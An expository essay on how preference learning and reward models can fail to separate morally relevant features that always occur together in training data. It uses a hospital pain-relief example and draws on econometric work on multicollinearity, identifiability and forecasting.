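# Learning intended values when morally relevant features always occur together in the training data

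## Features, preferences and what it means to learn a value

Preference learning teaches a machine what people value from the choices they make between examples. Its best-known use is in training language models. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a scoring function to many such choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The score is meant to track what the raters cared about, but it can fail to do so even when the raters are careful and the data plentiful. If two properties of an answer always occur together in the examples, the choices are equally consistent with raters valuing the first, the second, or some mixture of the two. Economists faced the same problem in the 1930s when they tried to separate the effects of quantities that moved together, and they called it multicollinearity.

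Suppose a hospital wants to train an assistant for patients in pain. The assistant can call a nurse, propose a change of dose, move a pillow or talk to the patient. The hospital shows raters pairs of short records, A and B, each describing one way the same patient's afternoon could have gone, and asks which is better. A feature is any measurable property of an outcome or response, such as the length or truthfulness of a written answer. Two features describe each record. The first, $x_1$, is relief, the number of points by which the pain fell on a ten-point scale. The second, $x_2$, is the relief that the patient reported, on the same scale. The two are equal in every record, so if the pain fell by four points, the patient reported four points of relief.

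Most people would say that relief is what matters and that the report is only evidence of it. The report is then a proxy, a feature that accompanies a valued feature in training but is not itself valued. The International Association for the Study of Pain supports part of this view in the notes to its revised definition of pain, which say that a human or an animal that cannot communicate may still be in pain. Easing the pain of a patient who cannot speak therefore has value even without a report.

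There is also a case for valuing the patient's report. According to the same notes, others should respect a person's report of pain, and Bornemann-Cimenti (2026), in *Inaudible and invisible*, argues that a clinician who doesn't believe a patient's testimony refuses to recognise the patient as someone who suffers. If that is right, an afternoon in which the patient says how she feels and the staff believe her may contain something of value that silent relief lacks. So the intended value, meaning the features and weights that people care about, might involve relief alone or both relief and the report. Someone who thinks the patient is the only authority on her own pain might even put all the weight on the report.

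The choice between relief and report matters because the two sometimes differ on real wards. In *Exploration of Hospital Inpatients' Use of the Verbal Rating Scale of Pain*, twenty participants described under-reporting their pain, some because they believed they tolerated pain well and others because they didn't want to seem "soft" or be a nuisance. Some also described over-reporting to influence whether they were offered painkillers. People interviewed for *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting* thought that others exaggerate so that doctors will take them seriously. An assistant trained on the hospital's records, where relief and report always occur together, will eventually meet such patients.

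### From choices to a reward

A reward model is a function that developers fit to human preferences, that scores outcomes, and that another system then learns to maximise. The simplest kind is linear:

$$r = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Each weight is the amount that one more point of a feature adds to the value of the outcome while the other feature stays where it is. Raters never state a reward, though. They only choose, so the model needs a link from rewards to choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the gap between their rewards:

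$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half, and a large positive gap gives close to one. Under this model, raters can therefore disagree with each other, or with themselves on another day, and they do so most often when two records are almost equally good.

Suppose $w_1 = 0.6$ and $w_2 = 0.2$. In record A, the pain falls by five points and the patient reports five. In record B, both figures are three. Then $r(A) = 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0$ and $r(B) = 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4$. The gap is 1.6, and $\sigma(1.6)$ is about 0.83, so about 83% of raters should pick A.

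Fitting runs the same calculation backwards, starting from the known choices and looking for the weights that make them most probable. The developer adds up, over all comparisons, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, and adjusts the weights to make the sum as large as possible. With the weights above, a rater who picks A contributes $\log 0.83$, or about $-0.18$, and a rater who picks B contributes about $-1.78$, so choices to which the model gave a low probability have a large effect on the weights. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that for a linear reward this is ordinary logistic regression, with the differences between the two records' features as the explanatory variables. Results from econometrics therefore carry over directly.

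Reward models for language models have the same structure but far more features. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a component that returns a single number. The features are the model's internal representation of the text, which has 4,096 dimensions in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues. These dimensions have no names like "relief" and "report", so it is harder to notice when two things that people would distinguish have always occurred together in the data.

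The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If we add 10 to every reward in the example, A scores 14.0 against 12.4, but the gap is still 1.6 and the prediction still 83 per cent. No set of comparisons can therefore reveal the absolute level of the reward. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that the shift may differ from prompt to prompt, since raters compare answers only within a prompt. In the hospital, a bonus of three points for every record about an elderly patient would cancel out of every comparison. Econometricians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely under the stated assumptions. In this sense, comparisons identify the gap between rewards but not their level.

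This is harmless because an added constant never changes which of two outcomes for the same patient ranks higher. An undetermined split between relief and report can change the ranking. Weights of 0.2 and 0.6 would also have given 83 per cent in the worked comparison, but they rank the records differently when a patient feels better and does not report it.

A good fit to the comparison data does not guarantee correct predictions for pairs missing from it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if the raters' preferences have the Bradley-Terry form, the best-fitting scores reproduce the true choice probabilities for almost every pair of the kind found in the data. If the preferences lack that form (for example, because raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), the best-fitting scores give the closest Bradley-Terry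 approximation, with more weight on pairs that occur often. Neither result covers pairs that never occur, and the hospital never showed anyone a pair that included a quiet patient whose pain had eased.

### What a weight means

Statisticians call such a weight a regression coefficient. The lecture notes *Interpreting Regressors* explain it as the difference in the average outcome associated with a one-unit increase in one variable while all the others stay constant. In their example, a positive coefficient on height in an equation that also includes body weight means that taller hurdlers do better than shorter hurdlers *of the same weight*. But tall people tend to weigh more, so the average tall hurdler could still be worse than the average short one.

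The same two readings apply on the ward. With $w_1 = 0.6$, if a record has one more point of relief than its rival and the same reported relief, its reward is 0.6 higher and about 65 per cent of raters should prefer it. If reported relief rises too, the reward is 0.8 higher and the figure is about 69 per cent. Relief and reported relief always rise together in the hospital's data, so the raters' choices provide plenty of evidence about the 69 per cent figure but none about the 65 per cent figure.

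In the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' column *Multiple linear regression 1* (2012), Terence Speed warns against taking "held fixed" for granted. The phrase sometimes makes no sense. If one variable is the square of another, for example, the first can't change while the second stays fixed. Speed also stresses that a coefficient depends on which other variables are in the equation. If the report is left out of the hospital's model, the weight on relief becomes 0.8, because it now includes the report's contribution too.

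Pain can ease in a patient on a ventilator who reports nothing, so relief does not determine report the way a number determines its square. A rater could judge a record of such a case, and the weight on relief therefore has a clear meaning. The only difficulty is that the hospital's records contain no such cases.

### Four different problems

An estimated weight can be unreliable for several reasons, which call for different responses. People often confuse these reasons because the result looks the same in each case.

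| Problem | What it is | Example on the ward | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect collinearity | An exact linear relation between features that holds in every example | Reported relief equals relief in every record | No |
| Near collinearity | A strong but inexact linear relation between features | A few stoical patients report less relief than they feel | Yes, but slowly |
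| Confounding | Something influences both which features appear and how raters judge them | Anxious relatives request more check-ins, which produce more reports, and they also prize reports more than other raters do | No, the estimate settles on a wrong value |
| Rating error | Judgements waver for reasons unrelated to the features | A tired rater picks the worse of two close records | Yes |

When relief and report are perfectly collinear, a million records are no better than a thousand for dividing the credit between them, because the two vary together in every record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw the same conclusion for text, where nobody can separate the effects of two underlying features of the answers if those features are perfectly correlated.

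When two features are nearly collinear, the data still contain a little information about how to divide the credit between them. Suppose the gap in relief differs from the gap in reported relief in only 50 of 10,000 comparisons. All of that information comes from those 50, and another 10,000 comparisons would add only about 50 more. Weaker correlations are common in real preference data. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of model answers scored on several qualities, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following, which is well below 1 but high enough to make the two harder to tell apart.

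The "yes" in the table depends on exceptions to the correlation continuing to appear at a steady rate. Pesaran and Smith (2017), in *Posterior Means and Precisions of the Coefficients in Linear Models*, distinguish this case, in which a large enough sample reveals the true weights, from one in which the correlation approaches one as the sample grows. In the second case, the estimates do not converge on the true weights however much data is collected. A hospital would move towards this second case if it trained its patients, year by year, to report exactly what they felt.

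Confounding can arise even when the features vary freely. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask a chatbot about niche topics and so receive answers full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than lay users do. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices will tend to overstate how much people in general want technical language. Collecting more choices in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

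Rating error is the most tractable of the four because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for it, predicting that 17 raters in a hundred will pick record B. For standard models like this one, the results that Liu and colleagues survey imply that the typical error in a weight shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves it. Even a steady level of carelessness does limited damage. Some of the models in their survey multiply the reward gap by a number for each rater's reliability. If that number were one half for everyone, the 83 per cent would drop to 69 and the fitted weights would be 0.3 and 0.1, which rank every pair of records exactly as before. But Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences in what raters value can bias the estimated reward.

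Misdiagnosing unstable weights can be expensive. If a team blames rater fatigue and pays for another hundred thousand labels, the labels will be worth the money only if rating error caused the instability.

### Where the question comes from

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch named this problem. His *Statistical Confluence Analysis by Means of Complete Regression Systems* (1934) describes three variables bound by two exact linear equations. When plotted in three dimensions, the observations all fall on a single straight line. A regression with three variables fits a plane, but infinitely many planes pass through that line. In the ward example, suppose raters had given each record a numerical score. The three variables are then relief, reported relief and score. One equation relates relief to reported relief, and the other relates the score to both. Each plane through the line corresponds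 to a different pair of weights on relief and reported relief.

Frisch worried most that the calculation does not always break down visibly. With perfect measurements, the formula for a coefficient gives zero divided by zero, and the analyst notices. Small measurement errors turn this into one error divided by another, which is a definite but meaningless number. Frisch called this "fictitious determinateness" and added that the usual standard errors suffer from it too, so they don't reliably reveal the problem. On the ward, a slightly faulty gauge of relief would make a perfect correlation between relief and report look slightly imperfect. The software would then return two precise-looking weights that reflected the gauge's errors, and taking more readings with the same gauge would not fix this.

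Frisch believed that a substantial part of the then-recent regression work on economic data was nonsense for this reason. He made an exception for experiments that the investigator controls, such as agricultural trials. Pesaran and Smith trace the word "multicollinearity" to his phrase "multiple collinearity", which meant that several linear relations held at once among all the variables, including the one being explained. Later writers narrowed the term to linear dependence among the explanatory variables, its usual meaning today.

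The link to preference learning is much more recent. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the task as causal inference. The pair of answers is like a treatment, the rater's choice is the outcome, and the question is what the rater would have chosen from a different pair. This question can be answered from observed choices under three conditions. The recorded choice must be the one the rater would make when given that pair, no hidden factor may influence both the pairs and the choices, and every combination must have some chance of appearing. The third condition is called positivity or overlap. Since no dataset could contain every possible text, they relax it to cover only combinations of relevant features. The hospital's records do not meet even this weaker condition.

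*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) addresses the same weakness, that a choice alone carries little information when irrelevant features accompany the preferred behaviour. It has people give a reason with each choice. If a rater writes that A was better because the pain eased, the reason is evidence about how the features should be weighted, and more choices between records in which those features always occur together could never supply it.

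## Collinearity: which combinations of values the data determine

The hospital's raters cannot divide the credit between relief and report, but their choices do settle one number. To find it, suppose that reported relief is always the same multiple $\varphi$ of relief, so that $x_2 = \varphi x_1$ in every record. Substituting this into the linear reward gives

$$r = w_1x_1 + w_2\varphi x_1 = (w_1 + \varphi w_2)\,x_1$$

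The two weights now appear only in the sum $w_1 + \varphi w_2$. If one weight rises and the other falls enough to keep the sum the same, the rewards don't change, so the choice probabilities don't either. Even unlimited data therefore determine only this sum.

On the ward $\varphi$ is 1, and weights of 0.6 and 0.2 add up to 0.8. Weights of 0.8 and 0, 0 and 0.8, or 1.8 and −1 fit the choices equally well, though the last pair would make a patient's report something to avoid. The identified set, meaning all the weights that fit unlimited data of this kind equally well, is the line $w_1 + w_2 = 0.8$.

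Training software usually gives no warning of this. Developers often fit weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most improves the fit. If both weights start at zero, each adjustment changes them by equal amounts, and they finish at 0.4 and 0.4. Now suppose the raters make the same choices, but the hospital stores reported relief on a hundred-point scale, so that $\varphi$ is 10. Each adjustment then moves $w_2$ ten times as far as $w_1$, and they finish near 0.008 and 0.079. Since each point of relief comes with ten points of reported relief, reported relief now accounts for about 99 per cent of the reward.

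### Estimable combinations

Statisticians call a combination of weights estimable if data of the given kind can determine it. *The Four Types of Estimable Functions*, part of the manual for the statistics package SAS, gives the exact condition for a regression. If the data are in a table with one row per example and one column per feature, a combination of weights is estimable if and only if rescaling the rows and adding them can produce its coefficients. Every row of the hospital's table is a multiple of $(1, \varphi)$, so $w_1 + \varphi w_2$ is estimable. The weight on relief alone is not estimable, because its coefficients are $(1, 0)$, which those rows cannot produce.

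The manual also covers a case with three features in which the third always equals twice the first plus three times the second. The general form that SAS gives implies that $w_1 + 2w_3$ and $w_2 + 3w_3$ are estimable, but none of the three weights is estimable separately. A hospital would create this situation if it computed a "comfort score" as twice the relief plus three times the hours of sleep and used all three as features. If relief and sleep varied independently and by similar amounts, comfort would correlate at 0.55 with relief and 0.83 with sleep. The collinearity would be perfect, but a developer who checked the features two at a time would find no correlation near 1.

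The lecture notes *Estimation and Inference with Non-full-rank Models* list three ways to proceed. The analyst can rewrite the model with fewer parameters, add constraints on the parameters, or draw conclusions only about estimable combinations. The hospital could merge relief and report into one feature with a weight of 0.8, impose $w_2 = 0$, or publish only the sum of the weights. Only the constraint produces a separate weight for relief, and that weight comes from the constraint, not from the raters. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior, also produce separate weights by adding assumptions to the data.

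### From ratings to comparisons

Raters on the ward choose between records instead of scoring them, so each row of the relevant table represents one comparison and contains the differences between the two records' features. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proves that the comparisons determine the weights in this kind of preference model if and only if the differences span the whole feature space, meaning that rescaling and adding them can produce any direction in that space.

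Because the logistic function is strictly increasing, two sets of weights predict the same probability for a pair only if they produce the same reward gap. If the differences do not span the space, some direction is perpendicular to all of them, and moving the weights in that direction changes no gap. On the ward, every difference is a multiple of $(1, 1)$, so the perpendicular direction is $(1, -1)$. Adding 0.4 times that direction to the weights $(0.2, 0.6)$ gives $(0.6, 0.2)$, which makes the same predictions. If the differences span the space, no such direction exists, and only one set of weights fits.

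The same theorem covers raters who attend to only some of the features in a given pair. It is hard to know which features a rater attended to, but if the developer knew that a rater had judged certain pairs on relief alone, those pairs would contribute rows of the form $(1, 0)$. The data would then determine the split, even though relief and report still moved together in every record.

Because only differences matter, a developer should check how the differences in the features correlate, rather than how the features themselves do. Suppose one patient always reports one point less relief than she feels, and another always reports three points less. Relief and reported relief are then not perfectly correlated across all the records, which could mislead a developer into thinking the data can separate them. But each comparison involves two afternoons of the same patient, so her habitual under-reporting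 cancels. The difference in relief still equals the difference in reported relief, and the raters' choices still determine only the sum of the values placed on the two.

*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) gives an equivalent condition, that the design matrix is positive definite. For the ward, this matrix can be built by multiplying each vector of differences $d$ by its own transpose and averaging the results:

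$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top$$

For any direction $v$ of length one, $v^\top D v$ is the average squared size of the differences along $v$. If $D$ is positive definite, this average is above zero for every $v$, so the comparisons contain some variation in every direction. On the ward, it is zero along $(1, -1)$.

Ranking football teams from match results alone requires a chain of matches linking every team to every other. The same work points out that a linear reward can remain identified without such links, because the same weights apply to every item. So it does no harm that raters never compare one patient's afternoon with another's.

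The number of comparisons is a poor guide to how much of the space they cover. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a person's choices between outputs to infer how much weight that person gives to each of several quality scores. Their radiology task has 29 scores, including four versions of BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. They prove that $n$ comparisons cover at most $n$ independent directions, and note that further comparisons may not add any. The choices provide no direct evidence about directions that the comparisons miss. A Bayesian estimate can still shift in those directions, but only because the prior links them to directions that the choices do provide evidence about.

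Shen and colleagues also require the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, and they fit a separate temperature parameter that measures how inconsistently the person chooses. This fixes the scale of the weights but doesn't determine how the weight is divided between features that always occur together. In the ward example, the choices would determine that the temperature is 1.25, but the weight on relief could still be anywhere between zero and one.

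### Near collinearity

If some patients report more or less relief than they feel, by amounts that vary from one afternoon to the next, the differences span the space and unlimited data determine both weights. How much a limited dataset reveals about each weight depends on the discrepancies between reported and felt relief. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem gives the exact relationship for least-squares regression. Udny Yule published an early form in 1907, Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved a version for time trends in 1933, and Michael Lovell extended it to any set of variables in 1963.

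Suppose raters give each record a numerical score and the hospital wants the weight on reported relief. An analyst could regress the score on both features at once. Alternatively, she could work in two steps:

1. Predict reported relief from relief, and keep the prediction errors. These are the amounts by which patients reported more or less than their relief would lead one to expect.
2. Regress the scores on those errors alone.

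The slope from the second step equals the weight on report in the full regression. The part of reported relief that relief predicts therefore does not affect the estimate. Repeating the procedure with the features swapped gives the weight on relief.

The usual method of fitting a logistic regression to comparisons solves a series of least-squares problems that weight each comparison by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that A wins. The weight is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.14 when the model predicts 83 per cent, and about 0.01 at 99 per cent. A comparison involving a patient who under-reports therefore adds little information if the two records differ so much that nearly all raters agree. The most informative pairs are those in which the choice is nearly even and a patient's report does not match their relief.

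For a regression with two features, the variance of an estimated weight is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_1) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s_1^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the rating error, $n$ the number of examples, $s_1^2$ the variance of the feature and $\rho$ its correlation with the other feature. The last factor is the variance inflation factor. With more than two features, $\rho^2$ is replaced by $R^2$, the share of the feature's variance that the other features together predict. At $\rho = 0.99$ the factor is about 50, so the hospital would need about 50 times as many examples for the same precision as with uncorrelated features.

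Another way to see how little such data contain is to count the comparisons in which the two features favour different records. If the differences are jointly normal, this share is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note. The formula has a simple geometric origin. Plot the differences in relief against the differences in report, then stretch the cloud of points until it is round. The region where the signs disagree becomes two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arccos\rho$. At a correlation of 0.63 the angle is about 51 degrees, and two such wedges take up 28 per cent of the circle.

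| Correlation between the differences | Variance inflation factor | Standard error, relative to no correlation | Comparisons in which the features point opposite ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.63 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 | 4.5% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 0% |

The last column matters most when raters make no errors. If record A is better on both features, an error-free rater picks A whatever the two positive weights are, so the choice provides no information about their ratio. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these comparisons still provide some information, because how often raters disagree depends on the size of the reward gap.

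Collinearity can leave economic data with far less information than the number of observations suggests. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) considers a model in which the growth of technology depends on the existing level of technology and on research effort, each raised to its own power. Technology and research effort have both grown at fairly steady rates. If their growth were perfectly exponential, the data would determine the ratio of the two exponents but neither exponent separately. In the actual data for 1948 to 2014, collinearity reduces about 67 annual observations to the equivalent of about three, although the ratio is still easy to estimate.

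One weakness of the inflation factor is that it depends on how the analyst describes the features. Gary Smith (1987), in *The Trouble with Multicollinearity Measures*, illustrates this with a model of household spending. One version uses current income and permanent income, which is roughly what a household expects to earn over the long run. In the data he cites, these correlate at 0.942, which implies an inflation factor of about 8.9. Another version replaces current income with temporary income, the difference between the two. The correlation drops to 0.452 and the factor to about 1.3, but temporary income has the same coefficient and standard error that current income had. The standard error doesn't fall with the correlation because temporary income varies less than current income.

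The ward's reward allows the same rewriting:

$$r = (w_1 + w_2)\,x_1 + w_2\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

The features are now relief and the reporting gap, which is the amount by which reported relief exceeds actual relief. These two features may be uncorrelated, but the weight on the gap is still $w_2$, and it is exactly as uncertain as before because the gap is nearly always close to zero. A developer who finds that a reward model's inputs are uncorrelated should therefore also check whether each input varied enough to determine its weight.

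### Is near collinearity only a shortage of data?

Arthur Goldberger thought that econometricians made far too much of collinearity. In a 1991 textbook passage that the econometrician David Giles reproduces on his blog, he parodied their treatment of it by coining the term "micronumerosity" for small samples and writing the chapter that a textbook might devote to it. In the parody, "exact micronumerosity" means having no observations. "Near micronumerosity" is subtler and very common in empirical economics, and testing for it requires "the judicious use of various fingers", meaning counting the observations.

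The joke has a serious argument behind it. The variance formula above contains the product $n(1-\rho^2)$, so 50,000 examples in which the features have a correlation of 0.99 give the same variance as about 1,000 examples in which they are uncorrelated. When a sample is small, the standard errors are large, and the analyst reports them without treating the regression as invalid. Goldberger's view is that near collinearity calls for the same response, and that special remedies for it are no better justified than special remedies for a small sample.

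His analogy fails for perfect collinearity, though, because more data of the same kind cannot remove it, whereas an analyst with no observations can end exact micronumerosity by collecting one.

Simulations support Goldberger when the model is correct. Van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis (2026), in *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results*, generated 1,000 datasets with a true coefficient of 2 for each combination of sample size, from 100 to 100,000, and variance inflation factor, from 1 to 50. With an inflation factor of 50, the average error was 0.99 in samples of 100 and 0.03 in samples of 100,000. In every condition, about 95 per cent of the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value, so the standard errors accurately reflected the imprecision that collinearity caused.

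The sociologists Winship and Western (2016) argue that this account is only partly correct, because near collinearity also makes estimates more sensitive to small errors in the model. Regression assumes that the features are uncorrelated with whatever else influences the outcome. If the features are nearly collinear, a slight violation of this assumption can greatly change the estimates.

A case from the ward shows how large the effect can be. Let relief have a variance of 1. Let the reporting gap, $x_2 - x_1$, have a variance of 0.01 and no correlation with relief. Suppose that raters also respond to something the model leaves out, such as how warmly the patient thanks the staff, and that patients who overstate their relief tend to be more effusive. Write $u$ for the effect of this on the ratings, and let $u$ have a covariance of 0.005 with the gap and none with relief. As the data accumulate,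 the estimated weight on report approaches

$$w_2 + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u,\; x_2 - x_1)}{\operatorname{Var}(x_2 - x_1)} = 0.2 + \frac{0.005}{0.01} = 0.7$$

The sum of the weights stays at 0.8, so the weight on relief falls from 0.6 to 0.1. A bias that adds only 0.0025 to the variance of the ratings is enough to cause this shift, while relief and the report that usually accompanies it contribute 0.64. If the reporting gap had a variance of 1, the same covariance between the gap and the bias would have moved the weight by only 0.005.

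More ratings would only make this wrong estimate more precise. If the ordinary rating error has a variance of 1, the standard error of the weight on report falls from 0.1 with 10,000 ratings to 0.01 with a million, while the estimate stays near 0.7. Comparisons can produce the same error if the bias equals half the reporting gap in every record, because raters then choose exactly as people with weights of 0.1 and 0.7 would, and the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly.

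Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, derive a general formula for a related case. An analyst wants the effect of $A$ on an outcome. Something unmeasured, $U$, also affects the outcome, with strength $\gamma$. The analyst controls for $X$, which equals $U$ plus an error $\varepsilon$. If the error is unrelated to $A$, the estimated effect of $A$ is wrong by

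$$\gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)\,\beta_{A\sim X}}{\operatorname{Var}(A)\,(1-R^2)}$$

where $\beta_{A\sim X}$ and $R^2$ come from a regression of $A$ on $X$. The factor $1-R^2$ in the denominator is the same one that inflates the variance.

The formula applies to a hospital with an imperfect gauge of relief. Suppose raters judge a patient's actual relief, perhaps from video, while the developer has only the gauge readings. Let actual relief have a variance of 1, and let the gauge and the patient's report err independently, each with a variance of 0.01. The formula gives an error of almost exactly half of $\gamma$. With a true weight of 0.6 on relief, the report gains about 0.3, and the fitted weights are roughly 0.3 for gauged relief and 0.5 for the report. The regression divides the weight on relief equally between the gauge and the report because they measure actual relief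 equally well, even though each is correct to within about a tenth of a point most of the time.

Dalal and colleagues also show that standard diagnostics can miss this. They simulate two studies with similar estimates (3.48 and 3.32), similar standard errors and almost identical scores on a common test of sensitivity to hidden confounders. One study is more vulnerable because its exposure is much more predictable from the measured covariate. They argue that research on smoking and lung cancer has become more vulnerable in the same way. Smoking in the United States follows social and economic status more closely than it did in the early 1970s, so an estimate from recent data depends more on having measured that status well.

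Simulations by van der Lubbe and colleagues support Winship and Western on this point: when the fitted model omitted a relevant variable, collinearity strongly amplified the bias, even at low inflation factors. Van der Lubbe and colleagues also warn against the common practice of dropping a feature merely to lower the inflation factor, since this can itself omit a relevant variable. Removing the report from the hospital's model would give the combined weight of 0.8 a very small standard error, but it would still be the wrong weight for a silent patient.

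Both sides are therefore right about different errors. Goldberger's argument concerns random error, which a large enough sample will reduce. Winship and Western's point seems more worrying for learning values from preferences, because developers can buy more labels but cannot model everything raters respond to.

### An experiment with truthfulness and instruction-following

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of correlated features on reward models directly. From UltraFeedback they took the scores for truthfulness ($z_1$) and instruction-following ($z_2$), which run from 0 to 5. In place of human choices they computed the preferred answer from a known reward:

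$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}z_1 + \tfrac{3}{4}z_2$$

The answer with the higher reward always won, with ties broken at random. Four training sets of 15,000 pairs each were then selected, in which the differences in the two scores correlated at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

The reward models never received the scores, so they had to learn something like truthfulness and instruction-following without them. Each consisted of a small neural network on top of the language model Llama-3-8B, which the researchers left unchanged. They trained three copies for each correlation and tested them on two sets of new pairs. The first set had the same correlation as the training data. The second contained only pairs in which the more truthful answer followed instructions less well, which gave a correlation of −0.8.

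| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on pairs with the correlation reversed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 |

On similar pairs, the correlation lowered accuracy by less than two points, so a developer who tested the models only on data like the training data would have seen little effect. On the reversed pairs, accuracy fell by almost seven points, which is nearly half of the models' advantage over the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even the models trained without any correlation did 4.8 points worse on the reversed pairs than on the similar ones, probably because the gap in reward is smaller when the two features favour different options. The correlation increased this difference to 9.8 points.

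The row for 0.6 is most relevant to ordinary practice, because the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. That correlation is trivial by the usual econometric standard, since the inflation factor is about 1.7 and van der Lubbe and colleagues report that researchers typically start to worry at 4 or 10. If the model had received the two scores and needed only to weight them, 15,000 error-free comparisons would have been ample. But the network also had to construct its features from the text, so the two-feature formula probably understates the problem. When truthfulness and instruction-following usually rise together, an internal feature that blends the two does nearly as well in training as one that keeps them separate. This problem is closer to Winship and Western's concern about slightly wrong models than to Goldberger's concern about small samples.

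None of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's four training sets has a perfect correlation, so unlimited data could still identify the reward. They describe the loss of accuracy as a statistical difficulty that arises when some combinations of features are rare, not as a fundamental failure of identification. They add that perfect correlation is unrealistic in practice. This is surely right for truthfulness and instruction-following, since plenty of answers do what the user asked but get a fact wrong. It is less obvious for relief and report. Many hospitals measure pain by asking the patient. If they enter the answer under both relief and report, the two columns agree in every record, even for patients who kept quiet about their pain.

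## When undetermined weights do harm: prediction and optimisation

A hospital might want its fitted model only for prediction. It could use the model to work out which of two new records raters would prefer, and so save the cost of asking them. The split between relief and report then makes no difference, provided that patients go on reporting as they did in the training records. Suppose $x_2 = \varphi x_1$ in every record, old and new. The fitted weights $\hat w_1$ and $\hat w_2$ may be wrong individually, but with enough data $\hat w_1 + \varphi\hat w_2$ equals $w_1 + \varphi w_2$. Then

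$$\hat r = \hat w_1x_1 + \hat w_2x_2 = (\hat w_1 + \varphi\hat w_2)\,x_1$$

$$\phantom{\hat r} = (w_1 + \varphi w_2)\,x_1 = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = r$$

and every prediction is right. Belsley (1984), in *Collinearity and forecasting*, called it an "old saw" that collinearity does not harm forecasts as long as it continues into the forecast period.

The same algebra gives the size of the error when the relation fails. If the fitted weight on report is too high by $t$, the weight on relief must be too low by $\varphi t$ to keep the sum right. For any record at all, the error in the reward is therefore

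$$\hat r - r = t\,(x_2 - \varphi x_1)$$

The bracket is the amount by which the record departs from the old relation, and the error grows in proportion to it.

Smith derives the corresponding result for near collinearity. Let the two features have a correlation of $\rho$ in the training data and $\tilde\rho$ in the new data, with unchanged variances. Uncertainty about the weights then adds this much to the variance of each forecast error:

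$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1-\rho\tilde\rho}{1-\rho^2}$$

If the correlation persists, the second fraction equals one, whether the features were correlated at 0 or at 0.99. If the training correlation was 0.99 and the new correlation is 0.9, the added variance is about 5.5 times as large as if the correlation had persisted. It is 50 times as large if the new correlation is zero, and almost 100 times as large if the correlation reverses to −0.99.

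Collinear training data can even improve forecasts. Smith shows that if the features will have a correlation of 0.95 in the new records, the best correlation in training is about 0.72. Estimating the weights then adds about a third less variance to the forecasts than it would with uncorrelated training data, which include more combinations of features that the forecaster will seldom meet.

In *Underidentification, Structural Estimation, and Forecasting* (1960), Ta-Chung Liu argued that economic theory required many more variables in each equation than the models of his day contained. With those variables included, the data probably could not identify the separate mechanisms. But he thought the best forecasts would probably come from reduced-form equations, which predict each outcome from outside conditions without separating the mechanisms behind it. According to Heckman's *Causal Parameters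 and Policy Analysis in Economics* (1999), Liu also considered it hopeless to estimate the effect of a new policy.

### Why acting on a model can break the relation

In the 1940s, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used a car to explain the difference between prediction and policy. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can establish precisely how its top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. The driver can use this relation to drive at a chosen speed, but it does not explain how the engine works, and it may fail when part of the car changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations hold too. The laws of thermodynamics have much more autonomy, since they still describe the engine after the gearbox is changed.

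The hospital's combined weight of 0.8 has little autonomy in this sense. It mixes the raters' values (0.6 for relief and 0.2 for report) with the patients' habit of reporting exactly the relief they feel. If patients began to report only half their relief, $\varphi$ would fall to 0.5 and the correct combined weight would be $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.7$, even though the raters' values had not changed. The hospital could adjust if it knew the separate weights, but not if it knew only the combined weight of 0.8.

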